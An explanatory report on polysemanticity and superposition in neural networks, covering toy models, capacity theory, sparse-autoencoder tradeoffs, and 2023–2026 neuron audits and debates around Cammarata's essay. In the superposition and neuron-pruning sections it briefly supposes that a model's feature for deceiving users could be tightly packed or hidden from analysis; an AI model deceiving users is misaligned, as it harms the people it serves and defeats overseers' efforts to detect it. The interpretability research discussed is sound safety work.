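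Elhage and colleagues found the same jump when they trained networks across a grid of sparsities and importances, and called it a phase change by analogy with water freezing. It gave them some hope that every model has a regime without superposition. However, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who reproduced the results, solved this smallest case exactly without biases and found that the best weights move smoothly between some solutions and jump between others.

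Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear reading of either feature in the two-feature code explains only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are. A reading with a ReLU explains 99% of it at $p = 0.01$. A researcher whose linear probe fails therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the information.

### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, two dimensions, and each feature active 5% of the time, Elhage and colleagues' network arranges the directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. The others are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. If feature 1 alone is active, at strength 1, and all the directions have length 1, the five readings before the bias and ReLU are

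$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

The ReLU removes the two negative numbers. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two false readings of 0.31, but it would reduce the correct reading to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening the directions. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the readings are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

This filter also weakens faint signals. With the same settings, a feature active at strength 0.5 gives a reading of 0.28, and one below 0.31 gives a reading of zero. The trained networks lengthened their directions and used negative biases, but the biases were slight.

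The filter fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, each suppresses the other, and their interference adds up on feature 2, which lies between them. The network then outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3. Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. The table compares the pentagon, using the length and bias above, with a network that stores two features perfectly and outputs the average for the other three. Each feature is either 0 or 1.

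| | Each feature active with probability 0.01 | Each feature active with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an active feature coincides with at least one other | 3.9% | 94% |
| Average total squared error, pentagon | 0.0013 | 1.51 |
| Average total squared error, two features stored | 0.030 | 0.75 |

The pentagon's error is about 23 times smaller for rare features but twice as large for common ones. Better training wouldn't remove the overlap. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of $n(n-m)/m$ on the total squared overlap of $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions. For five directions in two dimensions, the bound is 7.5, which the pentagon already achieves.

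Real features differ in how often they occur. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more common, the other directions moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But training gives a feature a clean direction only if that lowers the loss. A feature that represents deceiving the user may matter a great deal for safety but hardly help predict the next token, so it could well be among the features the model packs most tightly.

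Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions where possible, and those that never do tend to get opposite ones. This would explain why the meanings of a polysemantic neuron can seem unrelated. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, can share a neuron because they rarely appear together.

### The same effect in neurons

The hidden layer described so far has no neurons in the strict sense, because nothing makes one coordinate of $h$ special. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network, with a ReLU in its hidden layer, to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons could do this for only 20 features.

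When the features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron had a single meaning. At 3%, a small number of neurons were highly polysemantic and represented the less important features. At 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it had one meaning.

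### Adversarial examples

Superposition may also make a network easier to fool. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. If the features have perpendicular directions, an attacker who can change the input by a total distance of 0.1 can change the reading of a given feature by 0.1. In the pentagon, the attacker can spread the same change over all five features in proportion to their overlaps and shift the reading by 0.16, before the bias and ReLU. The squared error is then larger by a factor of 2.5, which is also the number of features per dimension.

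Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the network to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input, far more than a slight alteration. They hesitate to say how much this explains in practice, since there are good theories of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

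### Capacity, and what one meaning per neuron would cost

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the choice between storing, sharing and dropping as a problem of dividing up a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. It equals 1 for a feature with no interference, ½ for each feature in an opposite pair, and 0.4 for each of the five features in a pentagon. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, and those in the pentagon add up to 2.

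The best network divides capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity for it would still reduce the loss by more than this shared rate, and gets nothing if even the first increment would reduce it by less. Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns. If each increment of capacity reduces the loss by more than the last, the best network stores some features perfectly and drops the rest.

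Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with too few neurons. Features share dimensions there when

$$\frac{2}{k-1}\lambda < v_i < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that depends on how much capacity is available, and $k$ is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when they are usually near zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is zero except with probability $p$, when it takes one of two equal and opposite values, $k$ is $1/p$. At $p = 0.01$, features share if their value lies anywhere between 2% and 100% of the threshold. At $p = 1/3$ or above, they never share.

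So requiring one meaning per neuron, without adding neurons, makes the model drop most of the features in that range. The range is wider when features are rarer. A language model represents many rare things, so Elhage and colleagues expected it to lose many features under this requirement.

Avoiding polysemanticity may sacrifice less performance if the developer can add neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that the real limit is computing power. Mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each token, can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. In their preliminary comparisons, superposition was no longer the best strategy if only active neurons counted toward a network's computation. Real hardware can't fully skip inactive neurons, so the comparison gives an optimistic bound on what such designs could achieve. Scherlis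 and colleagues found that the amount of polysemanticity depends on the architecture, so developers may be able to change it without just enlarging the layer.

### Polysemanticity by accident

Work by Lecomte and colleagues suggests that a layer may mix features even when it has enough neurons to keep them separate, which the capacity account would not predict. According to the summary in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), the random initial weights can place a neuron near several concepts, so that it becomes polysemantic.

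Adding neurons may only slowly reduce how often features share one by chance. In a rough model, each of 100 features is assigned to one neuron at random. With 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features share a neuron, and the chance that none do is only 0.6%. Even with 10,000 neurons, there is a 39% chance that at least one neuron is shared, for the same reason that two people in a small group often have the same birthday.

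The reason a neuron carries two features affects whether separating them requires a tradeoff. If the layer has no room to represent them separately, separating them means giving something up. If the neuron carries both by accident while other neurons go unused, a better training method could separate them without that loss. Observing that a neuron has two meanings isn't enough to tell which case applies.

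### Limits on computing with shared neurons

A language model must compute with its features as well as store them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a network that receives true-or-false features in superposition and has to compute, for every pair, whether both are true. With 100 input features, there are 4,950 such pairs, each producing a new feature. They constructed a single layer that computes many more of these new features than it has neurons and leaves the results in superposition for the next layer. Polysemantic neurons can therefore carry out logical operations, at least in a network designed by hand.

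Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first limits on how many features a network can compute in superposition. Storing $d$ true-or-false features can take as few as on the order of $\log d$ dimensions. But for the family of tasks they consider, a layer of $m$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ features. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need about 20 dimensions to store and nearly 3,000 neurons to compute.

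This is mildly good news for anyone who hopes to list a model's features, because the number a layer can compute doesn't grow exponentially with its width. If the constant were 1 and the theorem's assumptions applied, the limit for a layer of 6,400 neurons, as in GPT-2 XL, would be roughly five million features. However, the bound applies to networks that must be able to handle every task in a family, and a particular task may be much easier.

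Reading features back also has limits. Suppose up to 100 features out of a million are active at once. According to the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect, again ignoring constants, a fixed linear map that reads every such combination accurately needs a layer at least 20,000 wide. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can succeed with a width of about 900, but this search requires knowing the features' directions. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature's value can be readable even when the data do not determine its direction, so researchers may be unable to find the features even if a good decoder exists.

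### Superposition and scaling

Language models' errors fall roughly as a power of the models' size. Shi and colleagues list these scaling laws among the things that researchers have tried to explain by superposition, citing Liu, Liu and Gore (2025).

Geometry suggests why a model's error could fall as a power law in its width. If a layer of width $m$ stores many more than $m$ features and spreads them out as well as possible, the average squared overlap between two features is about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves this average. If interference between features causes most of the model's error, the error should fall in the same proportion.

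Other mechanisms can also produce a power law. Zhao describes one in which a model learns the patterns in its data from largest to smallest, and its remaining error is the total size of the patterns it hasn't learned. If the sizes shrink as a power of their rank, the error also follows a power law, without any overlap between features. A regular scaling curve is therefore weak evidence for superposition by itself.

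If superposition does explain the curve, features should interfere with each other less in larger models, but each neuron wouldn't necessarily carry fewer meanings. When Elhage and colleagues doubled the hidden dimensions of their toy network, it stored twice as many features, as long as there were many more left to store. The number of features per dimension therefore stayed the same. The researchers leave open whether real models would ever grow large enough to run out of useful features.

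### A decomposition can mix features too

People who want to leave the model as it is and decompose it afterwards face a related tradeoff. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, compare three properties of a sparse autoencoder: how many of its units are active at once (the rate), how badly it reproduces the original activations (the distortion), and how far its units mix the true concepts. They measure the last of these by

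$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(\hat v_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the direction of unit $i$, the $v_\ell$ are the directions of the true concepts, and $m$ is now the number of units. If every unit matches one concept, $P$ is 0. A unit halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes ½.

Their first theorem is that requiring a lower $P$ can never improve the best available combination of rate and distortion. This is nearly true by definition, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from. The penalty can also be zero. Their second theorem is more informative. If the best autoencoder at a given rate mixes concepts, then any autoencoder that doesn't mix them and reproduces the activations at least as well must have more units active.

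For example, suppose two concepts always appear together. A single unit that represents both can reproduce the activations perfectly. Two units, one for each concept, can do the same, but both must be active each time, so an autoencoder trained to use few active units will learn the combined unit. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is partly a problem of the data.

This is almost the reverse of the toy networks, which tend to pack features together if they *rarely* coincide. The second theorem assumes that the true concepts have perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition to undo, but the autoencoder still mixes them because this uses fewer active units. A decomposition could therefore separate Korean text from HTTP requests but also create a new blend of two ideas that usually appear together.

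Other assumptions are also restrictive, including that each unit is a simple sum of true concepts. In a simulation with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, where the concepts can't all be perpendicular, penalising mixed units still made the other two properties worse. For language models, the true concepts are unknown and nobody can calculate $P$. The paper instead works out how any valid measure of mixing would have to behave, then tests whether the usual substitutes for $P$ behave that way on autoencoders for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models. No widely used measure clearly passed.

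### Average error and worst cases

A sparse autoencoder that reproduces a model's activations well on average may still miss something crucial on a particular input, so good average reconstruction does not support the universal claims that enumerative safety aims to make. The pentagon has the same problem. At an activation probability of 0.01, its average error is tiny, but it gets both features 1 and 3 wrong whenever they are the only active features.

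Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that we lack a bound on the effect of everything an explanation leaves out. Every method discards some detail as noise. They say that current methods are poor at choosing the level of detail at which to describe a network, identifying which parts matter at that level, and systematically ignoring the rest. For instance, a larger autoencoder may split a "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and there is no established way to decide which description is detailed enough for a given safety claim.

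They propose borrowing from renormalisation, a set of techniques physicists use to derive a simple large-scale description of a system from its fine details. In favourable cases, the techniques also show why the details can't affect the large-scale result. The equivalent for a language model would be a guarantee that the discarded parts can't change some safety-relevant behaviour, or at least a test for when they might.

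This seems like the right thing to ask for, and it changes what a solution to polysemanticity would have to include. An incomplete list of features could support a universal claim if researchers could prove that the missing features don't matter. Greenspan and colleagues offer a research agenda but don't yet have such a guarantee. They also acknowledge that the natural notion of scale is less obvious in a network than distance or energy is in physics, and that researchers still have to discover it.

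### What toy models leave open

In the toy networks, the researchers decided what the features were, made most of them independent, and set their sparsity and importance. Nobody knows these things for a language model. The toy networks' main task was to reproduce their input, whereas a language model has to compute something new from it. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear which of their results generalise. They expect superposition itself to carry over, but are much less sure that the pentagons and other neat shapes will. Zhao likewise describes the diagram of when superposition occurs as a conceptual map rather than a proof about every layer of every model.

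Real networks resemble the toy model in some ways. Both have clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. In the image network InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are probably rarer. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if that layer distinguishes among many rare uses of the same token. But superposition was proposed to explain polysemantic neurons, so their existence is a weak test of it.

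Researchers can also easily miscount a real neuron's meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and money might count as polysemantic, although it may only be detecting the word.

The rival explanations lead to different predictions. If neurons mix features by accident, the combinations should change when developers retrain the same model from different random weights. If superposition is the cause, the combinations should be partly repeatable and tend to involve features that rarely coincide. If recursive generalization is the cause, a neuron's meanings should be related. Researchers have to examine the neurons of language models to find out which explanation is right for those models.

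## Direct inspection of neurons in trained models

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by running many inputs through the model, collecting the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and looking for something they have in common. Whether the neuron then counts as polysemantic depends a good deal on the researcher and the tools. Researchers could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and about 70% of a sample from the same model in 2026.

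### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors described neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared some subtle property, they used feature visualization, which starts from noise and adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they concluded that the neuron responds to separate things.

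They also traced a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows, wheels and car bodies. This neuron feeds into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which would leave neurons free for other uses, and they called this superposition.

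This was a serious problem for their project of explaining the network by following the connections between its neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes the uninterpretable neurons as a roadblock for that kind of analysis. But one neuron and one circuit can't show how common polysemanticity is. Finding that out required applying the same test to many neurons.

### Scoring explanations for 307,200 neurons

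In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has too many for people to label. For each neuron, GPT-4 read a few passages marked with the neuron's activation on every token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4 received the explanation and new passages without the activations, and guessed the activation on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

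The team scored each explanation on a mixture of passages that activated the neuron strongly and passages chosen at random. Of the 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) had an explanation that scored above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 means the explanation accounts for about half of the variance in the neuron's activation. When the team used only random passages, 732 neurons (0.2%) had an explanation above 0.7.

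An explanation can fail this test for reasons that have nothing to do with polysemanticity. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or described it correctly and then guessed badly. Weak activations can also ruin the score of a perfectly good explanation. Suppose a neuron has one meaning, which comes up on a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds 10 to its activation there, and suppose the activation also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who predicts every strong firing correctly, and nothing else, gets a correlation of

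$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{100\,p(1-p)}{100\,p(1-p) + 1}}$$

If the meaning comes up on 0.1% of tokens, as it might in random text, the explanation scores 0.30. If the researchers choose passages where the meaning comes up on 5% of tokens, the same explanation of the same neuron scores 0.91.

A neuron with two meanings can also pass if the explanation names both. So 1.7% is the share of neurons that GPT-4 could explain to a certain standard on a certain mixture of text, and the share with a single meaning could be higher or lower. Even so, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the failure of these early tools to label more than a small fraction of neurons strengthened the belief that models cram unrelated ideas together.

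### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can explain one particular behaviour without labelling every neuron, but they need to know how many units are involved, because a person can study a circuit of a hundred units but not one of a million. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders, additional networks that researchers had adopted largely because neurons seemed unsuitable. They found that circuits made of MLP neurons could be just as sparse.

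Their method estimates each neuron's contribution from gradients. In its simplest form, gradient-based attribution computes

$$\text{contribution of neuron } i \approx a_i \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $y$ is some output of interest, such as how much higher the model scores "are" than "is". If a neuron's activation is 2, and $y$ rises by 0.3 for each unit that the activation rises, the estimated contribution is 0.6. The researchers can then rank the neurons, keep the most important ones, and test whether these really control the output.

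About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step task, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital (Dallas to Texas to Austin, for example). Small groups of neurons carried out individual steps, such as finding the state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

This is good evidence that polysemanticity does not make neurons useless for analysis, and the paper was accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. But it does not show that the neurons have single meanings. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests could appear in a circuit for Korean grammar without causing confusion, because the researcher knows the input is in Korean. Its response to HTTP requests becomes a problem for anyone trying to describe what the neuron does on every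 input.

ROTATE, a method from 2026, deals with that problem by splitting up the neuron's weights. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score that shows whether the neuron makes it more likely. If the neuron promotes one clear concept, a few related tokens will have very high scores and the rest will be near zero, so the distribution has high kurtosis. For example, 50,000 scores from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. If 50 of them rise to 20 standard deviations above the mean because their tokens are all words for weekdays, the kurtosis becomes about 83.

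ROTATE looks for rotations of the neuron's weights that make this number large. Each rotation picks out a "vocabulary channel", a component of the neuron that corresponds to a readable group of tokens. The search uses only the weights, so it doesn't require choosing texts or running the model on them, which avoids the trouble with random and selected passages. But the method depends on meanings that show up as words. A neuron in an early layer may mainly send later neurons a signal, which may not resemble any group of tokens.

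### Cammarata's rereading of the old evidence

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped make the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55 famous, withdrew his interpretation of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the neuron detects a V shape, the outline shared by a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he noticed this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

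The new label predicts responses that the old list of cats and cars did not. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are much better evidence for the label than the fact that one phrase can cover both cats and cars. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 contains more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that different kinds of object can share.

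In the revised version of his essay, published on 30 October, he makes a more careful claim. Head Topics reports that he describes the neuron as still detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The original description could still be partly right. If a cat's face activates the neuron much more than a plain V of the same size and contrast, "V shape" is only part of what the neuron responds to.

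Cammarata also rejects the circuit in which a car feature seems to spread into dog neurons. If the network had stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, later neurons should read that combination back out, and he says none do. He now thinks the connections are ordinary composition, in which parts useful for recognising cars also help to recognise other things. He knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

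Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He later retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer then became easy to interpret. This suggests that the original architecture caused much of the difficulty. The result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capacity argument, because the new network had no extra room to separate its features.

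He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, but these did not mix unrelated objects. For example, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for different cars. Superposition predicts that features that rarely occur together will share dimensions, as they did in the toy networks when space ran out. But most of these networks' neurons respond to visual properties of photographs, and language, with its huge number of rare names and phrases, may not produce the same result.

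### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its first meaning to related ones during training, then extends those in turn. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He traces the idea to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which he and colleagues published in 2021, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

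Someone who saw only the finished model would probably call this neuron polysemantic, because the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" have no obvious connection unless you know that "diy" came between them. Recursive generalization predicts that each new meaning should be close to one the neuron already had. Inspecting a finished model can't test this, but researchers can save copies of the model during training and examine the same neuron in each. Cammarata did so with a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1. He reports that even the least legible neurons he could find had spread to nearby meanings.

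Other neurons look polysemantic only because the person inspecting them has missed something. Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found that they also contained "pr" words. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to respond to unrelated things as well. In many of those passages the next word was "boat", but the tool used to inspect the neuron covered only the words before each activation.

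These examples are persuasive, but they also show why the claim is difficult to test, since almost any two things have some connection. Hyperdimensional makes up a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then explains that Italy makes all of them. An ingenious enough interpreter, or an AI system told to find the common thread, could invent a connection for many lists that have no real one. Researchers could measure the problem by mixing the top examples from two different neurons and asking the same interpreter what the combined "neuron" means. If the interpreter finds a single meaning in a large share of these fakes, then finding one in a real neuron is weak evidence that the neuron has a single meaning.

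Chains of related steps raise a similar difficulty. Each link from "iy" to "do it yourself" is sensible, but a long enough chain of sensible links can connect almost anything. To distinguish recursive generalization from arbitrary mixing, researchers need to set a limit on how far each step can go, preferably before they look at the neuron.

Even where Cammarata is right about the cause, some practical problems remain. For example, ablating the "do it yourself" neuron would still affect the model's handling of "iy". But he argues that the cause affects how researchers should study the network. Under superposition, the grouping of meanings in a neuron is close to arbitrary, so researchers have to untangle the whole layer before they can learn much from any part of it. If the meanings are related, researchers can learn from each neuron by itself without untangling the layer first.

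### What 1.7%, 70% and 90% measure

Cammarata's figures for language models are far more favourable than those of 2023. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues found a single main function for about 90% of neuron poles, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related functions, and the researchers could not yet explain about 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Hindustan Times reports his estimate that about 70% of neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500.

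A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, and newer models have two of them because of a change in how their neurons work. GPT-2's neurons can produce large positive numbers, but their output never falls below about −0.17. Most recent models, including Qwen3-32B, use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two lists of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and computes

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

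SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as the second factor and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its output weights to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts them when it is negative.

Examining the two signs separately makes sense because they have opposite effects, but it gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that means "Korean text" when positive and "HTTP requests" when negative has two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main role, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two meanings, one for each sign.

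The jump from 1.7% to 90% therefore doesn't measure progress on a single scale, because the two figures come from different models and count different things. In 2023, an explanation had to predict activations token by token with a correlation above 0.7, while the newer figure rests on a judgement about whether the strong activations amount to one job. The two figures for GPT-2 XL at least concern the same neurons, and the sampling error is small, since 70% of 500 has a margin of about four percentage points. But the 70% is also a judgement about meaning, and nobody can convert it into a correlation score.

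Neel Nanda objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts, who studies language models at Stanford, criticised the lack of a rigorous evaluation. That criticism seems fair for the essay, which its author calls a working hypothesis. The essay also comes from a company that sells interpretability and so has an interest in the answer.

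Cammarata concedes much of this. He says in a footnote that the share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one thing and how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. He included a number only because early readers felt lost without one, and he regards it as a rough guide. He puts more weight on whether the meanings that share a neuron are related, and says that in the small samples he has examined closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when they fired strongly.

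He and Nanda may agree about what many of these neurons do but disagree about what to call them. If so, testing what people can do with the labels might settle the dispute, though a better definition won't.

### Predicting what neurons do

Goodfire published such tests on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model that switches between blocks of neurons called experts.

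They began by removing weak activations. On each token, the chosen experts in a layer contain 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's meaning tends to become vague when its activation is weak. If the model predicts almost as well without weak activations, researchers can concentrate on strong ones, which are easier to describe.

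But a small average rise in loss can hide a large effect on something rare. Suppose some behaviour depends on weak activations and comes up on one token in 100,000. If removing those activations raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by 0.00005. That is an increase of 0.0025% on a typical loss of around 2, which nobody would notice in this experiment. A tendency to deceive people in unusual circumstances could be missed in this way.

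Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's meanings by tracing the circuits it takes part in. They identified which earlier neurons made it fire in a given passage and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This is a better criterion than whether a list of passages looks coherent to a person, though the researchers still have to decide how similar two patterns must be to count as one mode.

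They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. One neuron, for instance, fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about the very rich, as in Occupy movement slogans. Another AI model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

Random text makes the judge's task fairly easy. A passage about wealth inequality is easy to tell from a random web page, so a judge could do well with the description "text about inequality" without noticing the percent sign. Testing the details of the description requires near misses, such as a passage that mentions inequality and a 1% rise in wages. Accuracy on an even mixture can also be misleading when the neuron rarely fires strongly. If the judge is right on 95% of both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires strongly in one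 passage out of 10,000, only about one in 500 of the passages the judge flags will be correct.

Two of their other tests are more demanding. In one, the judge model simulated a neuron's activation token by token where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers then ablated the neuron and substituted the simulated values, which repaired 73% of the damage this procedure could repair. In the other, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than they did anywhere in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Vague descriptions would rarely allow this.

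Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings have a few functions, which a short description can cover. This is a weaker claim than saying that every neuron has one meaning. It answers much of Potts's complaint because they support it with measurements that could have contradicted it.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) pointed out that all the sparsity figures came from one model. Its pseudonymous author ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. This test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep, whereas the earlier test fixed the number of neurons.

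The share of neurons needed on each token fell with size in all four families of ordinary (dense) models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. This supports the idea that larger models use their neurons more selectively, although 21.5% is nearly three times the share that Tigges and colleagues kept. But the largest Gemma 3 model has far more neurons, so the number it needed on each token was about 20 times higher, at about 287,000 compared with 14,000, based on the models' published dimensions. Each neuron may be easier to understand in a larger model, but a full explanation of any one prediction has to cover many more of them.

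### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this work starts from the inputs that make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what the neuron contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it on 23 November.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, because the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description based on them did not mention John.

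Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This seems to remove a lot of polysemanticity, but only in one sense of the word. The neuron for "John" is very clear to a researcher who wants to know why the model produced that word, but it doesn't show whether the model is processing text about passwords or the Bible. Someone who used it to detect hacking would get false alarms from Bible lessons.

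They also tested the objection that facts are spread over too many neurons for anybody to read. The facts were distributed, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A distributed representation can therefore still be readable, which arguments from superposition often overlook.

In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using individual neurons for safety work. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with them worked about as well as methods that require training. These results are respectable for units already present in the model, but people who have labelled examples can often get a better detector without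 interpreting any neurons.

The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each push. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Single neurons can therefore have large effects when researchers force them, but a neuron that makes a model claim to be a pirate when pushed hard may do something quite different at its normal strength in ordinary text.

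### What remains unexplained

Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. An anonymous OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history, according to Hindustan Times. Interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were generally calmer and considered it decent work. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a parable and, according to IBTimes UK, did not accept the essay's conclusions. He had earlier doubted that understanding a model would be enough to align it, and that doubt would apply even if every neuron represented a single concept.

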